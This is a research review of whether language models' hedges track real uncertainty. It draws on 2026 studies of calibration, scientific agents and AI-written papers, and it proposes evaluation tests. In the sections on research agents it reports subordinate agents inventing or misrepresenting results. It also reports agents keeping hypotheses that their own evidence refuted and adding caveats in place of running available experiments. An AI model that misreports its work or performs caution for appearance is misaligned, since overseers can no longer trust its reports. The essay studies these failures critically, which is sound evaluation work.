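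The score compares forecasts that a model described with different phrases and measures how often the stronger phrase goes with the larger number. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0.5, before a deduction for phrases the model never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and none of the nine models exceeded 0.40 for certainty. All nine mostly used a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them the relevant statistics did not help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute the difficulty to choosing the words rather than to the arithmetic.

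The 0.37 probably exaggerates the problem. It is based on defining certainty as the number of observations a forecast is equivalent to, and GPT-5.4's score rises to 0.57 if certainty is defined by the variance of the estimates instead. The forecasts were also all fairly precise, with standard deviations of no more than about 7 percentage points, so a sensible model might never choose "completely uncertain", yet leaving the phrase out lowers its score. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that some moderate wording may be appropriate restraint on subjects like cancer. Still, 0.57 is far below 0.96. GPT-5.4 was much better at describing how likely something is than how firmly the evidence supports that estimate, and hedges in research often describe the latter.

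### When a model learns hesitation from another model

The closest evidence on imitators comes from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026). Among other comparisons, the paper examines two models before and after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which is full of hesitation and self-correction. It measures confidence from the probabilities the model gave each next word, and separately from its hidden states, the internal activations it computes while writing. The table gives the averages on graduate-level science questions.

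| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence from hidden states | Confidence from word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Both models sounded much less sure after training. Llama's confidence rose slightly on both measures, while Qwen's rose on one and fell by 0.09 on the other, far less than its decisiveness fell. Faithfulness, measured using the hidden states, fell from 0.82 to 0.53 for Llama and from 0.88 to 0.64 for Qwen. We would expect this if the models had learned to sound hesitant without becoming less confident. But the hesitation was in their working, where words like "wait" can be part of checking a step rather than a sign of doubt. The models also wrote about nine or ten times as much after training, which makes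 their texts from before and after hard to compare.

Imitation had the opposite effect in another comparison. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sounded more sure than its ordinary counterpart but had lower confidence as measured by word probabilities. Its faithfulness on difficult expert questions was 0.79, compared with 0.55 for the counterpart. DeepSeek-R1 answered better but was less decisive and less confident, so the model did not copy its teacher's caution. The effect of imitation seems to depend heavily on what the model was like beforehand.

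These results also depend on how one measures confidence. Across their main experiments, Gani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between the decisiveness of a piece of reasoning and its confidence as measured by word probabilities, but only 0.10 when they estimated confidence by sampling. Word probabilities partly reflect the phrasing itself, which may explain some of the difference. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even when wording rises and falls with confidence measured this way, a model can sound too sure throughout.

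*It's All Training* (2026) reports on four small models trained on synthetic text whose reasoning marked individual claims as confident or uncertain. Three of the four gave more accurate outputs when most of the markers in their reasoning were confident. For a 350-million-parameter model, the share of correct facts was 0.35 with mostly confident markers and 0.25 with mostly uncertain ones. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, scored 0.17 in both cases. A capable enough model can apparently learn from examples to use markers that track accuracy, though this comparison doesn't test whether the markers match the model's intrinsic confidence.

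### From trivia to research reports

Several features of these experiments limit what they imply about a model that imitates researchers. Liu and Cohan's prompt required the models to hedge ("Provide only your hedged answer"), and a model told to hedge may use hedges less carefully than it otherwise would. Most of the questions were factual, and the prompt asked for no more than two or three sentences. Liu and Cohan also switched off extended reasoning where they could, whereas a researcher hedges after working through the evidence.

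The models in the main comparisons had also received further training after learning to imitate text. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the overconfidence they saw to training on human ratings, because the raters disliked expressions of uncertainty. A model trained only to imitate text would not have had that training, so it might hedge more often and perhaps in better places. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes training that brings wording and confidence closer together, so the results are not a fixed limit on what models can do.

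The most basic limit of the sampling method is that a researcher can be entirely consistent in what she writes about weak evidence. If a careful researcher wrote up her single-model probe result twenty times, she would write each time that the probe "may work on other models", and no draft would contradict another. The method would give her a confidence near 1 and count her "may" as unfaithful, even though she hedged precisely because she had run one test on one model. An imitator that produced the same sentence twenty times would get the same score, whether its hedge depended on the evidence or only on how such papers are usually worded.

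## Do models that write cautiously also act cautiously in research?

A writer's next steps tell us more about whether she weighed the evidence than her wording does. We can't tell from the wording alone, even if twenty drafts all say a probe "may work on other models." But if she could easily test a second model and never does, her "may" probably did not express a doubt she was prepared to act on. Several studies from 2026 recorded what AI agents do with evidence, though few also examined the agents' wording.

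### What does a call for more evidence commit a writer to?

A researcher who writes "more evidence is needed" implies that more evidence could change her conclusion. If she means it, she gets the evidence when she can, takes it into account, and changes her conclusion if the evidence contradicts it. But she might never run a second test, or run it and write the same report anyway, or notice that it contradicts the first test and find a reason to set it aside.

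How much she should do depends on what is at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that recommending a probe that works is worth 10 to her lab, and recommending one that fails costs it 20. If she gives the probe a 60% chance of working, recommending it now has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

so she does better to hold it back and get 0. A test that settled the question would let her recommend the probe only if it works, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 6 for the test. If she were 95% sure of the probe, recommending it would be worth 8.5 without the test and 9.5 with it, so the test would be worth only 1. The price a writer will pay for evidence thus says something about her doubt, whatever words she uses.

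Sometimes a writer can't get the evidence, and all she can honestly do is add a caveat, so a missing test counts against her only if she could have run it.

### Evidence that agents gather and don't use

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. They used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two simple harnesses. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, mostly required following a procedure. Others required the agent to form hypotheses and test them. In one of these, the agent had to identify unknown ions in a limited amount of solution by adding reagents, heating the mixture or holding a sample in a flame. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.60 on the easiest version of that task and 0.28 on the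 hardest with the better of its two harnesses.

To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers turned traces (records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results) into graphs. A language model labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement or a commitment to an answer. It then drew arrows between related steps, such as from a hypothesis to its test or from evidence to the judgement it informed. A result counts as unused if no arrow leads from it to a later step, and a hypothesis counts as untested if no arrow leads from it to a test.

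| Share of traces with this pattern | Overall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result that the agent never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis that it never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No revision of any hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A revision prompted by contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

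In some of the traces behind these figures, a model writes cautiously but acts without caution. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out the structure of a molecule. It asked a tool for molecules with the right formula and received 20, including the correct one. It wrote that it could see several candidates in the list, but then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list.

In another trace, the same model compared the measured spectrum of an unknown molecule with a simulated spectrum of its best candidate. One signal came from six hydrogen atoms in the simulation but three in the measurement. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are approximations and can contain errors. A careful chemist might well write that caveat, but the model used it to keep a conclusion it had just rejected.

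A newer model makes similar mistakes. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on two tests in which an agent designs experiments to discover a hidden law. In roughly a quarter of the failed runs they could categorise, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Other runs failed because the agent made claims that its own data did not support or considered too few possibilities.

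### How careless are these agents?

The 68% figure appears to include any trace with at least one unused result, so it does not mean that agents ignored most of their evidence. An agent with a 93% chance of using each of 15 results would still leave at least one unused in about two thirds of its traces. Every tool output, even a list of files, also counts as evidence. This may be why unused results were most common in the procedural domains, at 82% of traces, and least common in the domains that call for hypotheses, at 60%.

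The labelling could inflate the figure further. The labelling model had instructions to omit an arrow whenever it was uncertain, so an agent that used a result without saying so would appear to have ignored that result. Three experts checked the labels in 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. They appear to have marked existing labels as right or wrong, which would not reveal arrows the model had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, including for its own traces.

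A lack of revision isn't always a fault, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The 71% of traces without any revision and the 26% with a revision prompted by contrary evidence add up to nearly 100%, so they are largely the same finding. Untested hypotheses are better evidence of incautious conduct, and they appeared in 63% of traces in the domains where testing hypotheses is the whole task.

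Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that stronger models know more but do not reason more scientifically. Their table suggests some improvement, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, revised its hypotheses in response to contrary evidence about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. The exact rates are uncertain, because the table gives 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, while the text of the same appendix gives 4% and 1%. The percentages also come from a labelled sample, apparently of 626 traces, rather than all 25,000 runs.

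The paper gives no comparable figures for human chemists, whose notebooks presumably contain some unused results too. All three models are older than the leading models of late 2026. More importantly for the question of imitation, Ríos-García and colleagues did not measure hedging. Their results show that these agents often failed to test and revise hypotheses, but not whether the agents wrote cautiously when they failed. The two chemistry traces do show cautious wording without cautious action, but the researchers chose them as illustrations.

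### Does a good example help?

Ríos-García and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles imitation from examples. They took tasks that an agent solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts and collected traces of its successes and failures. They then started new attempts at each task with part of one of its traces already in the agent's history, either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The system reran the recorded actions, so their results were real, and the agent continued as if it had taken those steps itself.

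Giving the agent one or two steps from a successful trace was enough to improve its results on a procedural task, building a machine-learning model to predict a property of materials. Early steps did not help the agent identify ions and molecules or plan chemical syntheses. Its success rates on those tasks rose only when it received nearly the whole successful trace.

According to the abstract, the faulty reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive near-complete successful traces. The experiment doesn't support that claim, because it measured how often agents succeeded rather than how they reasoned. Agents succeeded more often with near-complete traces, but they might have reasoned just as badly and finished a job that was almost done, or they might have reasoned better. Labelling the new traces the same way as the old ones would help separate these explanations.

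The improvement is also weak evidence that an agent can learn caution from an example, because each trace came from the task the agent was about to attempt, and a near-complete trace contained most of the answer. A developer who gives a model a researcher's old notebooks hopes it will handle a new problem as the researcher would have. Testing that would require a trace from a different task, ideally one in which the researcher tests an attractive hypothesis and gives it up.

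When agents received all but the last steps of a failed trace, their success rate in identifying ions and molecules fell to 12% or less. They seldom questioned the reasoning in their history, much like Swamy and colleagues' imitators, which kept repeating their own earlier actions. In the ion task, the repeated actions also used up some of the limited solution, which may have lowered the success rate by leaving too little for new tests. At least 40% of attempts still succeeded in the machine-learning task, which has no such limit.

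### Caveats in place of experiments

Agents that write papers allow a closer comparison of words and conduct, because the caveats in the paper can be compared with the checks recorded in the logs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was whether developers can measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

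The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and a separate allowance for running experiments. Each could also send drafts to AI reviewers. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personality paper a 2 and the tabular paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the conclusions the agents drew from them. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found its methods bizarre and thought its results seemed to come from choices made after the fact. He also called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", often so much that he could not tell what the agent had done. In the tabular paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would, which Viet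 Nguyen called "a huge leap".

The agents had received much the same criticism before they finished. Their own AI reviewer accepted none of their drafts in fifteen rounds of revision. In its final review of the tabular paper, it objected that failed tests of six hand-designed statistics do not show that better ones are impossible, which is essentially Nguyen's point. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents responded to fundamental criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could describe the paper as honest. In the personality paper, the AI reviewer eventually complained about the caveats too, calling one passage "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

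Narrowing a claim is the right response when better evidence is unavailable, but these agents had the means to look for it. The tabular agent rejected all six of its approaches within the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and did not try a fundamentally different one after that. It finished with about $1,800, or 59%, of its model budget unspent. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5. A careful researcher told that her evidence was too thin would presumably have used some of that time to get more.

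The unspent money may show poor planning rather than indifference to evidence. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learn from human data. When they repeated the tabular project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, and began larger tests of a promising one only when little was left. Its experiments were still too small to answer the question.

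The tabular paper also shows why a single report can hedge heavily and still claim more than its evidence supports. "No such signal exists" is a strong claim, and a handful of failed attempts is weak evidence for it, even though giving up a positive claim looks cautious.

One possible explanation is that finished papers leave out most of the research process, so they show caveats more clearly than other ways to answer criticism. A model that learned about research largely from papers might therefore treat a caveat as the normal answer. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their agents were not trained to imitate a particular researcher.

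Their evidence comes from two main runs, two earlier trial runs and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. The team released the reviews. The setup also limits what the runs can show about caution, because the agents had to produce a paper and so could not decline to draw a conclusion. This may be partly why one of them turned its failures into a negative result.

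### Where agents do check and revise

The same logs contain good evidence of care. After a harsh first review, the personality agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. It then tested a rival method with the same training budget and accepted the result, which overturned the main claim of its own paper. When Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by 24 hours, the agent spent nine of those hours on a new method, which failed, and it recorded the failure.

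When the tabular agent repeated its experiment on a second model, the result seemed to reverse its negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Five times across the project, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results, and each time the main agent caught the problem before it reached the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check that work, so it may have caught the problems more because of the instruction than because of any doubt of its own. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that agents had hidden experiments or distorted data to support a better story, although seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a question beforehand about likely failures had expected selective reporting. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

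Ríos-García and colleagues also found frequent checking in a separate analysis, in which experts rather than a model labelled 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The experts recorded 1,433 explicit attempts to validate a result, and only 276 places where the agent should have validated something and did not. But they also recorded 1,465 loops, in which an agent repeated actions without taking in anything new. The payroll model that opened the same view 29 times after imitating an expert had a similar problem. Counting checks is therefore about as unreliable a measure of care as counting hedges, because a check is useful only if its result can affect what the agent does next.

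These agents thus seem better at checking whether a number is right than at judging whether they have enough evidence for their conclusion. Checking a number has a clear procedure and often a clear answer. Careful researchers are judging the evidence when they call a result from a single model "preliminary", since every number may be correct and the evidence still weak.

If an imitator has the same weakness, its reports could have accurate details and suitable hedges and still recommend the wrong thing. The head of a lab could partly guard against this by comparing the caveats with the logs. A caveat such as "we tested only one model" means something different if the agent had no access to a second model than if it had access and stopped with more than half of its budget left.

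### Confidence in the answer and confidence at each step

An agent's stated confidence could help an overseer decide when the agent needs more evidence, if it predicts whether the agent will succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

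They point out that an agent can be well calibrated at every step and still badly calibrated about the result. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence at each of ten steps, is right 90% of the time at each, and succeeds only if every step is right. If its errors are independent, it succeeds in 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, of its runs. If the errors tend to occur in the same runs, it could succeed in as many as 90%, and if they always occur in different runs, it could fail every time. Likewise, accurate hedges on each experiment in a research report don't guarantee an accurate hedge on the conclusion.

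Lin and colleagues compare an agent's confidence with its outcomes, but not with its choices. An agent could estimate its chances accurately and then ignore the estimate. The two agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study came close to this when they first reported that they had finished. Their reports included a weak rejection from their own reviewer and a list of what they would do with more time, yet both had more than half of their model budget left. Given an extra day, one ran a single large experiment and the other submitted another draft that its reviewer had also rejected.

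A more direct comparison would set a price for further evidence and a penalty for a wrong recommendation, as in the probe example, and record the agent's stated confidence before it chose. An agent that says it is 60% sure but declines a cheap and decisive test is stating a figure without acting on it. If an agent says it is 95% sure but pays heavily for the same test, either it has more doubt than it expressed, or it has learned that researchers run such tests without learning how much the tests are worth.

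## Which tests separate calibrated restraint from stylistic hedging?

Seven tests could distinguish calibrated restraint from stylistic hedging. One is to offer a model more evidence if it gives something up in return. Some of the others compare the model's hedges with the truth or with what happens inside the model. The rest change something that should matter to a careful researcher, such as the amount of data, or something that should not, such as the tone an editor asks for. A model that hedges only as a matter of style can pass any one of these tests by a shortcut, so each test needs a check for the most likely shortcut.

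### Compare hedges on right and wrong claims

The simplest test needs only a set of checkable claims. Suppose two models each make 1,000 claims, get 300 wrong, and hedge 400.

| | Wrong claims hedged | Right claims hedged | Likelihood ratio | Hedged claims that are wrong | Unhedged claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 240 of 300 (80%) | 160 of 700 (23%) | 3.5 | 60% | 10% |
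| Model B | 120 of 300 (40%) | 280 of 700 (40%) | 1 | 30% | 30% |

The ratio should be well above 1 if a model's restraint is calibrated, as for model A, and near 1 if the model hedges out of habit. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) measures the uncertainty in a response by counting hedge words from a fixed list. This method would give both models the same score if every hedge here were a single word.

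A model that hedges by habit can still have a ratio above 1 if its habit varies by subject. Suppose half the claims come from a young field where 50% are wrong and half from a settled one where 10% are wrong. A model that hedges 70% of claims in the young field and 10% in the settled one, whatever the evidence for each claim, also hedges 400 in total. It hedges 180 of the 300 wrong claims and 220 of the 700 right ones, a ratio of 1.9. Within each field the ratio is exactly 1, so hedging rates should be compared within a field. Liu and Cohan found that the same hedge goes with different levels of confidence in different datasets, which is another reason not to pool them.

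The test can also underrate a careful writer, because a weakly supported claim may turn out to be true. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, 400 have weak support and 220 of those are wrong, while 80 of the 600 well-supported claims are wrong. A writer who hedged every weak claim and no strong one would have judged the evidence perfectly, yet she would have hedged wrong claims only 2.9 times as often as right ones.

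The figures also depend on what counts as a hedge and what counts as wrong. Bakhshi notes that automatic hedge detection varies considerably by domain, and Yona and colleagues point out that sorting answers into hedged and unhedged lumps together very different degrees of doubt. Grading the claims also takes work. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate how well a model's confidence tracks correctness from how often the model is correct. It comes with a corrected scoring program and 1,830 human decisions that check the program.

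### Change only the evidence

A more controlled test gives the model two descriptions of the same experiment that differ only in sample size. The probe caught 18 of 20 deceptive answers in one and 180 of 200 in the other. The detection rate is 90% in both, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97% for the small sample and from 85% to 93% for the large one.

The developer then samples perhaps 50 reports from each version. A model with calibrated restraint should hedge more and make fewer recommendations when the test is small. A model that hedges because papers about probes usually do should hedge at the same rate in both versions.

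*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with medical cases, though it measured stated confidence rather than hedges. Confidence was highest when the evidence was strong and clear, and lowest when it was equivocal and some information was missing. Missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points after adjustment for the other factors. Conflicting information lowered it by less than 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

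An imitator with the same weakness would hedge when nobody had tried the probe on a second model, but not when the probe had been tried there and failed. The failure is a stronger reason to hedge, so the test needs cases with contradictory evidence as well as cases with thin evidence.

A model that hedges without caution has probably learned to attach hedges to certain phrases. It might write "preliminary" whenever it reads "we tested one model", without considering what one model can establish. A developer can check for this by keeping the phrase and changing the claim. One success is weak evidence that a probe works on every model, but one clear failure refutes that claim, so the refutation needs little hedging. A model that hedges both conclusions equally is probably responding to the phrase. A developer can also check whether the model hedges when weak evidence looks strong, such as when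 six replications all reused one faulty test set.

### Change only the style

If an editor asks a careful researcher to sound blunter or more tentative, the researcher can change her wording, but her decision about the probe should stay the same because the evidence hasn't changed. The table gives invented figures for how often three kinds of writer would recommend the probe.

| Writer | Weak evidence, blunt | Weak evidence, tentative | Strong evidence, blunt | Strong evidence, tentative |
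|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the evidence | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows its own wording | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Uses hedges as decoration | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A decision that changes with the writing style is a bad sign, but stability doesn't show much by itself. A model whose hedging is decorative can also pass this test, because it recommends the probe most of the time whatever the style. Only comparing its decisions under weak and strong evidence distinguishes it from a careful writer.

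Wording can affect what a model concludes. Zhou found that confident phrases in a prompt lowered GPT-3's accuracy, and that verbs that presuppose a fact caused much of the drop. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named only 14% of countries' capitals correctly, although it got every one right after many other phrases. Phrases that weaken a claim also led it to spread probability more evenly over possible answers. Newer models may be less sensitive, but a report's opening sentence could still influence its recommendation in the same way.

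To test whether the style of a report influences a model's decision, a developer can ask for the decision before the report in half of the runs and after it in the other half. If the style affects only the decisions that come after the report, the model is probably following its own prose. The style instruction must not contain a reason to decide differently. For example, "be blunt, we have to choose today" gives the model a reason not to wait, which a careful researcher would take into account.

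### Separate what the researcher knew from what the model knows

The clearest test of a model that imitates a researcher uses subjects on which the two have different information. Copied hedges should appear where the researcher lacked good grounds for a claim, while calibrated hedges should appear where the model lacks them. Suppose the researcher hedges 10% of claims when she has good grounds and 60% when she doesn't. A model that only copies her hedges should show the same rates when its claims are sorted by her grounds, even where its own grounds differ.

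| Who has good grounds? | Copied hedging | Hedging calibrated to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 10% |
| Only the researcher | 10% | 60% |
| Only the model | 60% | 10% |
| Neither | 60% | 60% |

Calibrated and copied hedging look identical when the researcher and the model have equally good grounds for a claim, which may often be the case in an ordinary evaluation. To separate them, one can take the model's hedging rate when only the researcher has good grounds and subtract its rate when only the model has them. Copied hedging scores −50 percentage points and calibrated hedging scores +50.

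A model that scores 0 may mix the two patterns equally or hedge everything at one rate. The difference between "neither" and "both" distinguishes these cases, because it is 50 points for the mixture and 0 for the constant rate.

To build the test, developers could draw claims that only the researcher can support from unpublished experiments and failed runs in her notebooks. For claims that only the model can support, they could look for results that other groups have replicated since she last wrote about them. They would also have to question the model beforehand to confirm that it had learned about the replications, since training on a paper may have had little effect on it.

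The prompt matters more here than in the other tests, because a model told to "write what she would have written" is right to copy her outdated doubts. The model should instead be told to write a report that a lab will act on, using whatever information it has. A good score doesn't show that a model can weigh evidence. The model might hedge only on subjects it has seldom read about, and still treat one successful probe on a familiar subject as conclusive.

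### Put a price on being wrong, and on finding out

If a model's hedges express doubt, raising the cost of an error should make it more reluctant to commit itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by giving models 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With confidence *c*, answering is worthwhile when

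c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. For the lab that gains 10 from a working probe and loses 20 on a failing one, λ is 2 and the threshold is 67%, so a 60% chance was not enough.

The models kept answering almost everything, even on very hard exam questions and with penalties up to 100. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's choices on those questions matched the best policy for its own stated confidence only 19% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash's matched 40% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Their stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, which is correct because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right.

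Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold for the models, abstaining whenever the stated confidence fell below it. This improved every model's average score on the hard questions, with GPT-5-nano's rising from −0.69 to almost 0. The researchers take the gain as a sign that the confidence was often useful but that the models did not use it. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they all remained negative, and never answering would have scored 0 without using the confidence at all.

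Models can behave quite differently when the prompt encourages them to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded how much probability it put on its answers. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and a prompt that included the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the questions' difficulty or subject did.

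GPT-4o's abstentions still did a poor job of separating wrong answers from right ones. It had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly at first, and only 69.1% of its remaining answers were correct. Assuming its answers otherwise stayed the same, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A model's caution can therefore be of little use to the reader even when the model acts on its confidence.

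Buying evidence resembles research more than abstaining does. With the lab's payoffs and a price of 3, a careful researcher buys a decisive test if the probe has a 60% chance of working, but not if it has a 95% chance. A habitual hedger might buy it in both cases or in neither.

The tests offered to the model should include some useless ones, such as rerunning the same data through the same program. Lin and colleagues argue that what matters during an agent's run is whether a different step now would change the outcome, not just how likely the run is to fail. By the same reasoning, even a very doubtful researcher has no reason to give anything up for a test that cannot change her decision. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports the opposite of the fault Wang and colleagues found, so a willingness to give something up for help is evidence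 of judgement only if it depends on how useful the help is.

The wording of the prompt can determine a test's result. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 to abstain if its confidence fell below a stated threshold, it abstained less than 5% of the time under their original prompt until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. Testers who had tried only the original prompt might have concluded that Gemma could not follow such a rule. A model that imitates researchers may also have seen few of them weigh decisions in points, so stating the stakes in computing time or days of delay would probably make the test fairer.

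### Supply the result that the caveat asks for

The tester first asks the model what result would remove its caveat. The model might reply that the probe would have to work on two more models from different developers. In a fresh session, the tester then supplies that result along with the original one and asks for a new report.

If the caveat was based on the evidence, it should weaken or disappear, and the recommendation should become more favourable. If it was a habit, it should remain or be replaced by an equally general one. For comparison, testers should use other sessions to present either an irrelevant result of similar length or a failure on one of the further models. The failure should strengthen the caveat.

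How much the caveat should weaken depends on the new result. Suppose the probe has a 60% chance of being sound, a sound probe passes on a new model 90% of the time, and a probe that relied on a quirk passes 30% of the time. Each independent success then triples the odds that the probe is sound, from 1.5 to 4.5 and then to 13.5, which raises the probability from 60% to 82% and then to 93%. A researcher could therefore reasonably mention some doubt after the first success, but repeating exactly the same caveat after the second would be hard to defend.

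A model might drop its caveat only because the new data match the condition it stated. Another version of the test can detect this by using data that fit the condition's wording but not its purpose. For example, the two developers may have built their models from the same base model, so their successes are barely independent. A careful researcher would keep her caveat and explain why.

New doubts are harder to interpret. After one caveat is resolved, the model may raise another about the choice of test questions. This is good practice if the new data revealed the problem, but if the problem was just as visible in the first description, the model may be adding a caveat because reports of this kind usually have one. Repeating the procedure helps, since a careful researcher should eventually run out of objections worth answering.

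### Look inside the model

Researchers can also search a model's activations for a direction, meaning a particular pattern of change in them, that goes with hedging. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared the activations *h* for questions that a model answered with many expressions of doubt and questions it answered with few:

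r = mean of h (doubtful wording) − mean of h (confident wording)

They scaled this difference to a standard length and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering:

h ← h + αr

The answers became more tentative with a positive α and more assertive with a negative one. The effect appeared in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a direction from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

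A model can have such a control without it following the model's own uncertainty. To check whether it does, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how widely they were spread over the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had a correlation with doubtful wording of 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on the three sets of questions. The lowest figure is partly an artefact, because Llama declined 43% of the questions in that set, and a model that says "I don't know" every time is doubtful in its wording but perfectly consistent in its answers. The average correlation was 0.34 for the 8B model and 0.60 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

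Ji and colleagues then steered Llama 3.1 8B towards doubt where its sampled answers varied more than its wording suggested. Confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of responses on average. Most of that drop came from giving fewer wrong answers overall, as refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Only 3.4% of responses after steering were wrong answers with a hedge. Correct answers fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%. Steering in random directions also helped, but only a little. The method only adds doubt, so it can't remove needless hedges such as "preliminary".

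The extra refusals suggest that this direction affects what the model does as well as how it sounds. A similar experiment could steer an imitator's hedging and record whether the imitator also ordered a second test of the probe. If only the wording changed, the hedges and the conduct would seem to have separate causes.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for an internal estimate of accuracy that a model does not express. They trained one probe to predict from a model's activations how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In one model, the first probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. Yet the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions (cosine similarity below 0.04). Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain information about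 their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

That may be right, but the researchers trained the accuracy probe on marked answers, so part of the judgement could come from the probe rather than the model. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they stated their confidence as a number rather than through hedged wording.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence. Gemma 3 appeared to assess its answer just after writing it, before the prompt asked for a rating. When the researchers took activations from that point in a low-confidence case and put them into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Those activations explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 10% for measures based on word probabilities. However, information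 about correctness was also readable at points where steering had no effect, so finding a signal is not enough to show that the model uses it.

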